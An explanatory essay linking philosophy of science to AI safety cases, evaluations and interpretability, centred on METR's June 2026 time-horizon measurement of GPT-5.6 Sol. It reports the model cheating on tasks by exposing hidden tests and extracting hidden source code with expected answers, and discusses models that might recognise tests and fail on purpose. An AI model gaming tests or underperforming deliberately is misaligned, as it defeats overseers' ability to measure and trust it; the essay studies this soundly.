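# Theories, interpretability frameworks and safety cases for AI: what they are and how they are justified

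## What theories, scientific models and safety cases are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation have relied on safety cases for decades, and by 2024 academics, governments and developers had taken up the idea for artificial intelligence (AI). The evidence in an AI safety case comes mostly from evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system does, and sometimes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Philosophers of science have long asked what a theory consists of, how it connects with what people can observe, and what would count against it. Safety cases, evaluations and interpretability raise the same questions. Philosophers disagree about the answers, and this matters in practice because a result that refutes a theory on one account may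 not refute it on another.

### Three accounts of a scientific theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) sorts the accounts into three families, the syntactic, the semantic and the pragmatic. A pendulum is enough to show how they differ. Take a weight on a string of length ℓ. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. The part of gravity that pulls the weight back along its arc is mg sin θ, where m is the mass, g the acceleration of free fall (about 9.81 metres per second squared) and θ the angle between the string and the vertical. The mass cancels, which leaves the equation of motion

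θ″ = −(g/ℓ) sin θ,

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. For small angles sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and the equation then has a simple solution. The weight swings to and fro with a period T = 2π√(ℓ/g), whatever its mass.

On the syntactic account, a theory is a set of sentences consisting of axioms, everything that follows from them by logic, and correspondence rules, which tie the theory's vocabulary to observation. The account grew out of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists of the 1920s and 1930s, and was the standard view until the 1960s. Frigg's *Models and Theories* (2023) illustrates the basic idea with Newton's *Principia*, which defines unfamiliar terms such as "quantity of matter", states the laws of motion as axioms, and then deduces theorems over hundreds of pages. For a pendulum, the axioms include Newton's second law. The correspondence rules equate the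 length ℓ with the distance a tape measure shows between the pivot and the centre of the weight, and the period T with a stopwatch reading over one full swing. Reports of particular observations are not part of the theory. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, gave the example "the length of the pendulum is 245.3 cm". Given that length, the theory entails a period of 3.14 seconds.

A test is then a comparison between sentences. An experimenter times the swing, writes down the result, and checks whether her sentence agrees with the deduced one. Suppose she released the weight from 30 degrees and measured 3.20 seconds. At least one premise must be false, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which. Here it is the small-angle assumption, since a pendulum's period grows with the width of its swing (physics.info). It could instead have been a correspondence rule, if for instance the weight's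 true centre was lower than she had measured.

Correspondence rules are also the part of the syntactic account most open to attack. If they are part of the theory, an experimenter who replaces her stopwatch with a light gate has changed the theory of mechanics, which is not how physicists talk. The philosopher Frederick Suppe made this objection. But nothing else in the theory connects its symbols with an actual pendulum, so leaving the rules out is also a problem. *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories*, a paper that favours the pragmatic account, grants Suppe's point but argues that his own account has the same problem.

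On Suppe's own account, the semantic one, a theory is a family of scientific models, and the sentences in a textbook describe those models rather than the world directly. The pendulum family includes the ideal pendulum, which is a point mass on a weightless string without friction, as well as the damped pendulum, the double pendulum and many more. One way to present a model is as a set of paths through a state space, an abstract space with one dimension for each quantity that can vary. A pendulum needs two dimensions, angle and angular speed. The ideal pendulum's path is a closed loop, while the path of a pendulum with friction spirals in towards the point of rest. Newton's laws are trivially true of these models because physicists build the models to satisfy them. The blog post *Review of Giere's account of scientific theories* (2024) quotes Ronald Giere, a prominent defender of the account,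 on the grandfather clock in his living room. Giere held that in mechanics the word "pendulum" applies to the idealised models, and is connected to the weight in the clock only by the weight's similarity to them.

The claim that can be true or false is a further hypothesis, that this clock resembles that model in certain respects and to a certain degree. Bas van Fraassen, another defender, required more than similarity: the structure of the measured phenomena must exactly match some part of the model. On either version, the experimenter compares the model of the pendulum with a model of the data rather than with raw readings. To make the data model, she times twenty swings, discards the one where her thumb slipped, averages the rest and attaches a margin of error. For the 30-degree swing, the small-angle model does not fit the data, but the model with the full sin θ does. This doesn't count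 against mechanics, because the experimenter had picked the wrong member of its family of models. The theory itself is in doubt only when no reasonable member fits.

This may not be much of an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes, in its discussion of analogies, that a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation. A family of mathematical structures alone therefore cannot distinguish a theory of pendulums from a theory of circuits, so somebody has to say in words which one they mean. Frigg concludes that theories have both linguistic and non-linguistic elements, and that the hard part is explaining how they work together. This view seems safer.

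Similarity is also incomplete as an account of representation, because anything resembles anything else in some respect, as Giere conceded. Someone has to choose which respects count, and people choose them with a purpose in mind. Giere therefore included the user in his definition, in which a scientist S uses a model X to represent a part of the world W for purposes P. This moves the semantic account some way towards the pragmatic one.

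On the pragmatic account, a theory contains standard examples, instruments, skills, standards and the aims of the people who use it, as well as sentences and models. Mauricio Suárez and Nancy Cartwright, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that machines and techniques also hold theoretical knowledge. One example is the pendulum that the British army captain Henry Kater invented in 1817. The formula for a pendulum's period needs a length, but the mass of a real metal pendulum is spread along the rod, so nobody can see where the effective length ends. Kater's pendulum swings from either of two pivots. Once an operator has adjusted it so that both periods agree, the distance between the pivots is the length that the formula needs. Surveyors measured local gravity with such pendulums for about a century. They relied on an instrument and an operator's skill that do not follow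 from Newton's laws, although the principle does.

On this account, testing a theory means finding out whether the whole arrangement does its job accurately enough. For a one-metre pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, the small-angle formula is wrong by just under 0.2 per cent. That error doesn't matter in a classroom, but a clockmaker who used the formula to set the pendulum's length would end up with a clock that loses more than two and a half minutes a day, and a surveyor who used it would calculate g as 9.77 instead of 9.81. *Pendulum*, an article in a physics journal, works through the corrections needed to measure g to four significant figures. The account describes scientific work well, but someone with enough freedom to choose the purpose can protect almost any theory from almost any result. Its supporters have also written far more about models than about theories, a criticism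 made in *What's wrong with the semantic conception of scientific theories*, which itself supports the account.

The terms "observation term" and "theoretical term", from the syntactic tradition, recur in arguments about AI. An observation term is a word whose application people can settle without relying on the theory under test, such as "length" or "swing" in a test of pendulum mechanics. A theoretical term, such as "force" or "proton", gets its meaning at least partly from the theory in which it occurs. Whether a word is an observation term therefore depends on which theory is under test, and an experimenter may rely on the electronics in her stopwatch as long as she is not testing electronics. Newton drew a similar line when he defined "quantity of matter" but left "time" and "place" to ordinary usage. In AI testing, "the program printed the number 42" might count as observational and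 "reasoning ability" as theoretical, though philosophers dispute how sharp the line is and on which side test results fall.

### Scientific models and AI models

The word "model" has two separate uses in this field. A scientific model is a simplified or abstract stand-in that people use to reason about something else, called its target system. For example, the ideal pendulum is a scientific model of a pendulum clock. It idealises the clock by replacing the real weight with a point and the real string with a massless one, and the physicist then reasons about the replacement. Idealisation differs from approximation, which describes the real system inexactly, as when someone says that the clock's period is roughly two seconds.

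Logicians use "model" differently, to mean a structure that makes a given set of sentences true. Many models in physics are models in both senses. Newton's two perfect spheres in otherwise empty space satisfy his axioms, and they also represent the sun and a planet. But a scientific model does not have to be based on a theory. The Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the rise and fall of predator and prey populations, came from common-sense assumptions and some calculus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it as a model independent of any theory of its subject. Much AI research similarly has plenty of models and few general laws to derive them from.

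An AI model is a trained network, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, adjusted during training, and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The name comes from statistics. Early language models assigned probabilities to sequences of words, so they were scientific models of text. Engineers now use the word for the product, much as car makers do. In safety research, the AI model is usually the target, which researchers build scientific models to understand. Some of those scientific models are small trained networks, and so are AI models too. They are simple enough for a researcher to work out in full, and the researcher hopes that what holds in them also holds in large networks.

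An AI system consists of an AI model and whatever the developer has put around it, such as input filters, staff who watch for misuse, and rules about who gets access. The same model can therefore be part of a safe system or an unsafe one.

### What evaluations, interpretability results and safety cases claim

Suppose testers give an AI model 40 tasks that involve breaking into computers, and it completes none of them. Strictly, this shows only that no output passed the scoring with the instructions, tools and number of attempts used. Testers usually want to claim more, for example that the model cannot do such work, which is a claim about its capability, or that it would not do such work when it had other options, which is a claim about its propensity. Either claim requires reasons to think that the tasks resemble real break-ins and that the scoring is correct. The capability claim also requires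 a reason to think that the model performed as well as it could.

Interpretability results concern the inside of a network. For every input, a network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A researcher might claim that a certain pattern in the activations represents the fact that a text is in French. She might also claim that the network uses this pattern, so that altering it changes the output as expected. The two claims need separate support, because a pattern can reliably accompany French text without affecting the output. To test whether the network uses the pattern, she has to intervene on the activations. Even a successful intervention covers only the inputs she tried, and she needs a further argument to extend the result to other inputs.

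A safety case draws on results like these to reach a conclusion about risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objectives state what must hold for the system to be safe enough, the arguments explain why the objectives hold, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope specifies the system and conditions that the case covers. In the paper's illustrative sketch for a large AI system, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope covers anyone with a free online account, and it includes an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. It also allows a margin for a year of improvement in the prompts and software that people build around an AI model, and the developer has to prepare a new safety case once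 improvements have used up that margin. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

Unlike a checklist, a safety case must reach a conclusion about outcomes. A developer who has run the best available tests must still explain why having done so makes the system safe enough. The burden of proof is on the developer because reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Safety cases became established after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, in sectors where safety had meant complying with fixed design rules. Critics argued that these rules gave companies little reason to assess their systems thoroughly. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. Most practitioners think that safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical evidence is thin, and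 critics have warned that a poor case can give a false sense of assurance. People also disagree about how much an argument must contain to count as a safety case.

A very small safety case needs only three nodes. Imagine a developer who wants to offer an AI model, M, to the public.

- Claim: M, offered through a monitored service, does not raise the risk of a major cyberattack to an unacceptable level.
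- Argument: M would help an attacker substantially only if it could carry out break-ins above a certain difficulty, and it cannot.
- Evidence: in an evaluation, M completed none of 40 tasks at that difficulty.

This is an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought such arguments could work for the systems of the time. For much more capable systems, they expected developers to argue instead that the safeguards are effective, or that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.

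A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. In M's case, one defeater is that the testers ran M without the software tools that a real attacker could connect to it. M still failed all 40 tasks, and it may not be dangerous, but the failures no longer justify the conclusion that M cannot do the tasks. Epistemologists call this an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the claim itself is false. The developer could respond by repeating the evaluation with the tools, or by changing the service so that users cannot connect any. Failing again with the tools would remove the doubt, but if M succeeds, the argument loses a premise and the developer needs a different argument.

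The safety case's claim therefore depends on its argument, the argument depends on the evaluation, and the evaluation must itself be justified as a measure of what M can do. Careful reasoning cannot make up for a misread score, but an evaluation can be a good measurement even if the safety case that cites it fails. Interpretability is most naturally used when the developer suspects that M's behaviour is misleading. If M might recognise a test and fail on purpose, another 40 tasks would settle little, and the developer may examine the activations for signs of what M is doing. The safety case then also depends on the researchers having read the activations correctly, which needs separate support, for example from trials on networks where they already know the answer.

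A safety case is meant to cover one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework is a policy for all of a developer's most capable systems. A developer may argue in a safety case that a system stays below the danger thresholds in its framework, but then it must also explain why systems below those thresholds are safe enough. A theory is broader than either. Newton's mechanics applies to every pendulum and to planets, while a safety case is more like an assurance that a particular clock in a particular hall will keep time to within a minute a week until its next service.

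But that assurance depends on mechanics, and the case for M also depends on something general. Its evidence supports its argument only if AI models that fail tasks of this kind, with good tools and enough attempts, also cannot do the corresponding work outside the test. That premise is not specific to M. One method of writing safety cases states such premises separately and calls them assurance theories. It is still an open question whether they are theories in any of the three senses, and therefore whether a safety case contains theories at all. A defender of the syntactic account would ask for the laws and the predictions that follow from them. The premises would count as theories more easily, perhaps too easily, under the pragmatic account, because it allows for standards and know-how.

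## Whether a test result is an observation: METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. The model often cheated, so the answer depended on how METR counted the runs in which it did. The same set of runs gave 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A developer could cite any of the three figures as evidence in a safety case. Philosophers have long argued about whether science has a level of plain observation on which people with different theories can agree, and METR's result is a good case for testing their answers.

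### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 50% time horizon of an AI model is the length of task at which the model has an even chance of success, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works, which is usually a fraction of the human time.

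*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, as is common for the longest tasks, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

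Next, METR runs the AI model as an agent, using a program called a scaffold that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and amount of text. An automatic scorer marks each attempt. Software and staff then look for attempts in which the agent may have exploited the scoring, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the mark.

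The last step is to fit a curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. If p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of length t, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k (ln h − ln t),

where p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and k that best match the record of passes and failures. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, the odds are even and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the odds are simply h/t. An agent with a two-hour horizon then has an 80 per cent chance at a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance at an eight-hour one. Real agents seem to be near this value, since *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter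 of the 50% horizon.

The curve is a summary, and individual tasks may not behave as it predicts. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve is also based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's scale.

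### The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The June figures come from *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, in which METR (2026) reported more detected cheating than it had found in any other public model run with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

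| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating can change the time horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. With k equal to 1, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success. If cheating counts as failure, the odds are four to six and the horizon is about 11 hours. If the cheating runs are discarded, the odds are four to three and the horizon is about 21 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are seven to three and the horizon is about 37 hours. The spread in METR's actual results is wider, partly because so much of the cheating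 occurred on long tasks. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It also regards its task suite as unreliable above 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains the general problem using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from five to 66 hours. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals in the table, but METR would still have to decide which row to use.

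METR's standard method, which counts cheating runs as failures, is not neutral either. An agent that copies an answer might have been able to work it out, so marking the run as a failure records the agent's propensity to take a shortcut when one is available, not its capability. The 11.3-hour estimate would understate capability if the agent could have solved some of these tasks without cheating, and would overstate it if reviewers missed some cheating, since those runs still count as successes.

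METR added none of the June figures to its running list of horizons. In August 2026, the latest entry was still an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but METR still has to decide how to score an agent that reads the answer.

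### Carnap's two vocabularies

Carnap gave the classic account of the boundary between observation and theory in *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts* (1956). He put terms such as "blue" and "hot" into an observation language, which all its speakers understand completely, and terms such as "electron" into a theoretical language. Correspondence rules connect the two languages but need not define the theoretical terms. One rule might connect temperature with a thermometer reading, for example, but temperature also applies where nobody can put a thermometer, such as the middle of the sun. The division is meant to let people with rival theories test them against observations they agree on, as when two physicists who disagree about electrons agree that the needle on an instrument moved.

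METR's vocabulary seems to fit the distinction between observational and theoretical language. "The file was written" is an observation statement, or close to one, and "horizon" is a theoretical term. The automatic scorer applies the correspondence rule that a task was solved if the output passes the tests. This rule failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed tests on tasks it had not solved, so reviewers apply a longer rule, which also requires the agent not to have cheated.

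The three figures then come from applying three correspondence rules to the same observation sentences. On the syntactic account, the rules are part of the theory, so "horizon" means something slightly different in each row of the table and the figures do not conflict. But METR treats them as three estimates of one quantity, as any reader would. Suppe's objection that a new stopwatch should not change the theory of mechanics applies here too.

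### The objections of Putnam, Maxwell and Hanson

Hilary Putnam, in *What Theories Are Not* (1962), argued that Carnap had confused the question of whether people can observe a thing with the question of whether a word comes from a scientific theory. If observation words are those that apply only to observable things, there are hardly any, because people can apply almost every word to something too small or too remote to see. Newton, for example, used "red", which is as clear an observation word as any, to describe corpuscles too small to see. Conversely, "angry" and "loves" describe states that nobody sees directly, but they don't come from any scientific theory.

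The METR case supports Carnap's point, because "written" and "cheated" don't fit neatly into either his observational or his theoretical vocabulary. Both are everyday words rather than scientific terms, but they can apply to things nobody observes directly. A program can write a temporary file that no person ever displays, and a reviewer has to infer cheating from what the agent did and what the task allowed.

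Grover Maxwell's *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962) argues against a sharp boundary between observation and inference. People see things through air, a window, spectacles, binoculars and a microscope, and observation doesn't obviously give way to inference at any point in that series. A METR reviewer could similarly watch the agent's commands as they appear, read the log the next day, search the log for keywords, or read only the runs that another AI model has flagged as suspicious. METR uses both keyword searches and language models to flag runs. Drawing the line between observation and inference at any of these steps would be arbitrary.

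Maxwell was right about the series, but he used it mainly to argue that things do not become less real by lying beyond an arbitrary line. A gradual boundary can still separate clear cases, as dusk separates day from night. Carnap agreed that the boundary was gradual. In the 1930s he had called a predicate observable if a person can decide, after a few observations, whether it applies, and that is a matter of degree.

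Norwood Russell Hanson made a deeper objection in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined Johannes Kepler, who believed that the earth turns, watching the dawn with Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun goes round the earth. Hanson argued that in an important sense they do not see the same thing, because observation is "theory-laden", meaning that what people know organises what they see and is not added to it afterwards.

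Two reviewers could read the same intermediate submission from GPT-5.6 Sol and see different things. One, who knows how the scorer works, would immediately see an attempt to expose the hidden tests, while the other would see untidy debugging code. Hanson is right that neither would first see neutral characters and then interpret them, just as a fluent reader doesn't see shapes before words. But both reviewers could still report which characters the submission contained and what the scorer returned, as Kepler and Tycho can both report that the gap between the sun and the skyline is growing. The reviewers could then use those reports to argue about whether the submission was an attempt to expose the tests.

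### Four repairs

Carl Hempel once defended a division like Carnap's, but around 1970 he gave up the word "observational" and asked instead which terms were available before the theory was introduced. These terms may depend heavily on older theory, as long as scientists already know how to use them. David Lewis drew the same distinction in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He called the two classes T-terms and O-terms, and explained that the O stood for "old" or "original", not "observational".

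Lewis also gave a recipe for defining new terms using old ones. One writes the theory as a single long sentence and replaces each new term with a variable, and the new term then names the only thing that fits the description. Defined this way, a model's measured horizon is the number h at which the curve, fitted by METR's procedure to the scored runs and the human times, crosses 50 per cent. Anyone who understands "run", "pass", "hour" and some statistics can understand "horizon". The weak spot is the old term "pass", because people disagree about what should count as a pass for GPT-5.6 Sol.

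"Cheated" is also an old term that even a child understands. Yet two people who understand it can disagree about whether an agent exploited a bug or made clever use of something the task's author forgot to forbid. A word is therefore not a safe starting point for a test just because people already understand it. Words that attribute a motive, such as "scheming", are even harder to apply than "cheating", which METR defines only by what the agent did and what the task allowed.

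Van Fraassen took a different approach in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He accepted that all language is shaped by theory, and he classified things, rather than words, as observable or unobservable. A thing is observable if, under some circumstances, a person who was present would perceive it unaided. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could go and look at them. An electron is not, even if it leaves a clear track in a cloud chamber. Van Fraassen needed this distinction for his view that accepting a theory means believing only what it implies about observable things.

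Van Fraassen's line between observable and unobservable things is in the wrong place for METR's purposes. The text on a reviewer's screen is observable, but a stored file is a pattern of electric charge in a memory chip, so it counts as unobservable, like an electron. So do a network's activations, even though researchers can read them out exactly. A time horizon is a number, so it isn't the kind of thing anyone could see. An evaluator wants to know which claims people can check without first settling their dispute, and nobody in this dispute doubts that the files exist. Van Fraassen may still be right about what a cautious person should believe exists.

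James Bogen and James Woodward, in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), distinguished data from phenomena. One of their examples is the melting point of lead, about 327 degrees Celsius. Scientists infer the melting point from a series of thermometer readings rather than observing it. The readings vary because of impurities, the instrument and the person reading it. They are data, which reflect the particular conditions of one experiment, while the melting point is a phenomenon, a stable feature of the world that other people can find by other methods. Scientists use theories of metals to explain the melting point, not each reading.

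In METR's case, the logs and the human times are data, and the time horizon is a candidate for a phenomenon. For earlier AI models it was a fairly good candidate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* takes the clear trend in the horizons as a sign that METR was measuring something real. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026 with more tasks and different testing software, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, which is the kind of stability Bogen and Woodward ask of a phenomenon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, changing one debatable step in the analysis changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, so METR has not yet established a phenomenon for this model.

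A result may also be stable only across a certain range of tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. He calculates that AI models succeed 80 per cent of the time at internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the extrapolations give lengths 33 and 41 times as great. The comparison is rough, because the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment, and the tasks and the people who set the human times differ from METR's. Still, a gap of that size suggests that METR's horizon applies to self-contained software tasks but not to work in general. The next section discusses construct validity, which concerns whether a score reflects a wider ability.

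### Which version survives

The four views sort METR's vocabulary differently.

| Claim | Carnap | Hempel and Lewis | Van Fraassen | Bogen and Woodward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The file was written" | Observational, if reading a log counts as observing | Old term | Text on screen observable, stored file not | Data |
| "The task was solved" | Depends on a correspondence rule | Old term | Same screen, more theory in the word | Data after scoring |
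| "The agent cheated" | Depends on a correspondence rule | Old term, narrowed by METR | Same screen, more theory in the word | A judgement about which data to use, and how |
| "The horizon is 11.3 hours" | Theoretical | New term, definable from old ones | A number, so neither | Candidate phenomenon |

Putnam's examples show that Carnap's division of the whole language into observation terms and theoretical terms fails. Its purpose still matters, because people who disagree need some claims that they can settle together. Hempel and Lewis were right that which claims these are depends on the theory in dispute, but they leave out that people may share a word and still be unable to agree where it applies. Carnap's older criterion fills this gap if it is also tied to a particular dispute. A word then counts as an observation term in a dispute if both sides already understand it and can settle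 whether it applies by a procedure that neither side's theory has to justify.

On this version, the same word can be an observation term in one case and not in another. "The task was solved" is an observation term when the scorer compares an output with a known answer and nobody suspects a shortcut, as in a great many of METR's runs. It stops being one when an agent has read the answer. The same is true of "cheated". Extracting the expected answer from hidden source code is cheating on any sensible reading of METR's definition, and both sides could agree on that. They might not agree about an agent that guesses the form of the hidden tests from the wording of the task. "Horizon" is not an observation term in any dispute about GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. Somebody testing a theory about how horizons grow over the years might treat the older, stable values as observations, but would have no reason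 to treat any of the three June figures that way.

Bogen and Woodward's distinction is compatible with this one, since it concerns how far a result holds beyond the experiment that produced it. An evaluator needs both. Agreement about the logs lets people who dispute a result argue from the same evidence, but she is justified in reporting a time horizon only if it is stable under different methods.

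### Is any evaluation free of theory?

Someone who follows Hanson could reply that this still concedes too much to Carnap, because theory enters METR's procedure long before anyone argues about cheating. METR picked tasks that a program can score, which assumes that success on such tasks is evidence of ability. It orders them by how long they take people, although some tasks that are quick for people are hard for AI, and vice versa. Those times depend on whom METR hired, a group that Witkin calls small and biased in *Against the METR graph*. The logs also contain only what someone chose to record.

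The most worrying step comes before the main runs, when METR tries the AI model on a small set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and corrects what it calls spurious failures. It seems that METR can know a failure is spurious only if it already has an idea of what the model can do, which is what the test was supposed to measure. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Physicists disputing an early claim to have detected gravitational waves could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they needed a working detector to know that. If AI evaluations have the same structure, then no log is neutral, and two camps with different ideas about AI could each keep correcting the test until the results fit those ideas.

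In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR rejected all three numbers, then judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Citing that judgement as further evidence for the trend would be circular. METR did not do this. It used the trend to judge the risk, but not to pick a figure for its chart.

The argument shows that every evaluation depends on some theory, but not that every evaluation depends on the theory it is testing, and only that would stop the evidence from deciding anything. The logs of GPT-5.6 Sol depend on theories about operating systems and electronics that both sides accept. Testers can also often escape Collins's circle by identifying a spurious failure by its cause. If a tool crashed or the agent ran out of its text allowance, the tester can see this in the log without judging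 the model's ability. Correcting a failure would be suspect if the log showed no such cause.

Suppose two researchers disagree about the cheating. Ada thinks that finding and exploiting a hole in a test takes the same skill as solving a hard task, so she trusts the high figure. Ben thinks it takes very little skill, so he trusts the low one. They can still agree that the agent opened a certain file, that the file contained the expected answer, and that the submission repeated it. They can also agree on what each way of scoring gives, since METR published all three results. As a further test, they can agree to close the holes and run the long tasks again. Ada expects GPT-5.6 Sol to solve most of them without cheating, and Ben expects it to fail. Both can read the log without first giving up their theory of ability, and the result would count for one theory and against the other.

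Something like this has already happened with METR's older results. Nguyen and Fithian accepted METR's observations but rejected its theoretical assumption about difficulty. Using the same data, they produced horizons that predicted the outcomes of runs better than METR's in their tests.

But a researcher in Ada's or Ben's position would have to take METR's word about which runs involved cheating, unless METR or OpenAI released the logs. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

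Agreement on the logs also does less to determine the score as tasks become more open-ended. In one task in METR's November update, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether the designs were useful. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. Two researchers could agree on the text of every proposal, with no hidden answer file to argue about, and still record different scores because they disagree about what makes an evaluation good.

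## What a reasoning benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose an AI model correctly answers 800 of the 1,000 questions in a reasoning benchmark, and nobody disputes the scoring or suspects cheating. Strictly, the score describes only its answers to those 1,000 questions. If the developer announces that the model can reason, that is a much broader claim. People who hear it will expect the model to follow a legal argument or plan a delivery route, because a person who does well on a reasoning test usually can.

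Psychologists call an attribute like reasoning ability a construct, because testers can only infer it from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. How to establish it for a reasoning benchmark depends partly on what kind of claim "the model can reason" is.

### Capabilities as dispositions

"Can reason" resembles "soluble" and "fragile", which philosophers call disposition terms. These terms describe what a thing would do under certain conditions, so a vase can be fragile without ever breaking. Carnap wanted to introduce such terms using only observation terms. He could not simply define "soluble" as "dissolves whenever it is put in water", because in the logic he used, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Anything never put in water would then count as soluble, including a wooden match that burned up yesterday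 without ever getting wet.

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

If someone puts x in water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at time t.

Because the test condition comes first, the sentence determines whether things in water are soluble and leaves the question open for everything else. The burned match therefore no longer counts as soluble by default. Further reduction sentences can cover some of the remaining cases, but they also add predictions that may be false. Suppose one sentence ties "can reason" to scoring above 75 per cent on benchmark A, and another ties it to scoring above 75 per cent on benchmark B. Together they imply that no AI model that takes both benchmarks will pass one and fail the other.

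Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also analyse capabilities with a conditional. On their account, an AI model has the capability to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the network. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at that task, so a model can "try" without having a will.

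They propose testing whether the model is attempting the task by changing the input. If it is, its output should change when the input changes in ways that matter for the task, and otherwise stay the same. For example, a model that answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34 may have added the numbers, or it may be following an earlier instruction to answer 57 to everything. Changing 23 to 24 would distinguish the two cases, since a model that adds would now answer 58. If the earlier instruction had instead been to answer with a random number between 50 and 60, replacing "+" with "plus" would probably change the answer, although the sum is the same.

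Benchmarks have had the same problem. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an early language model, scored well on questions about whether one sentence follows from another by relying largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse once researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

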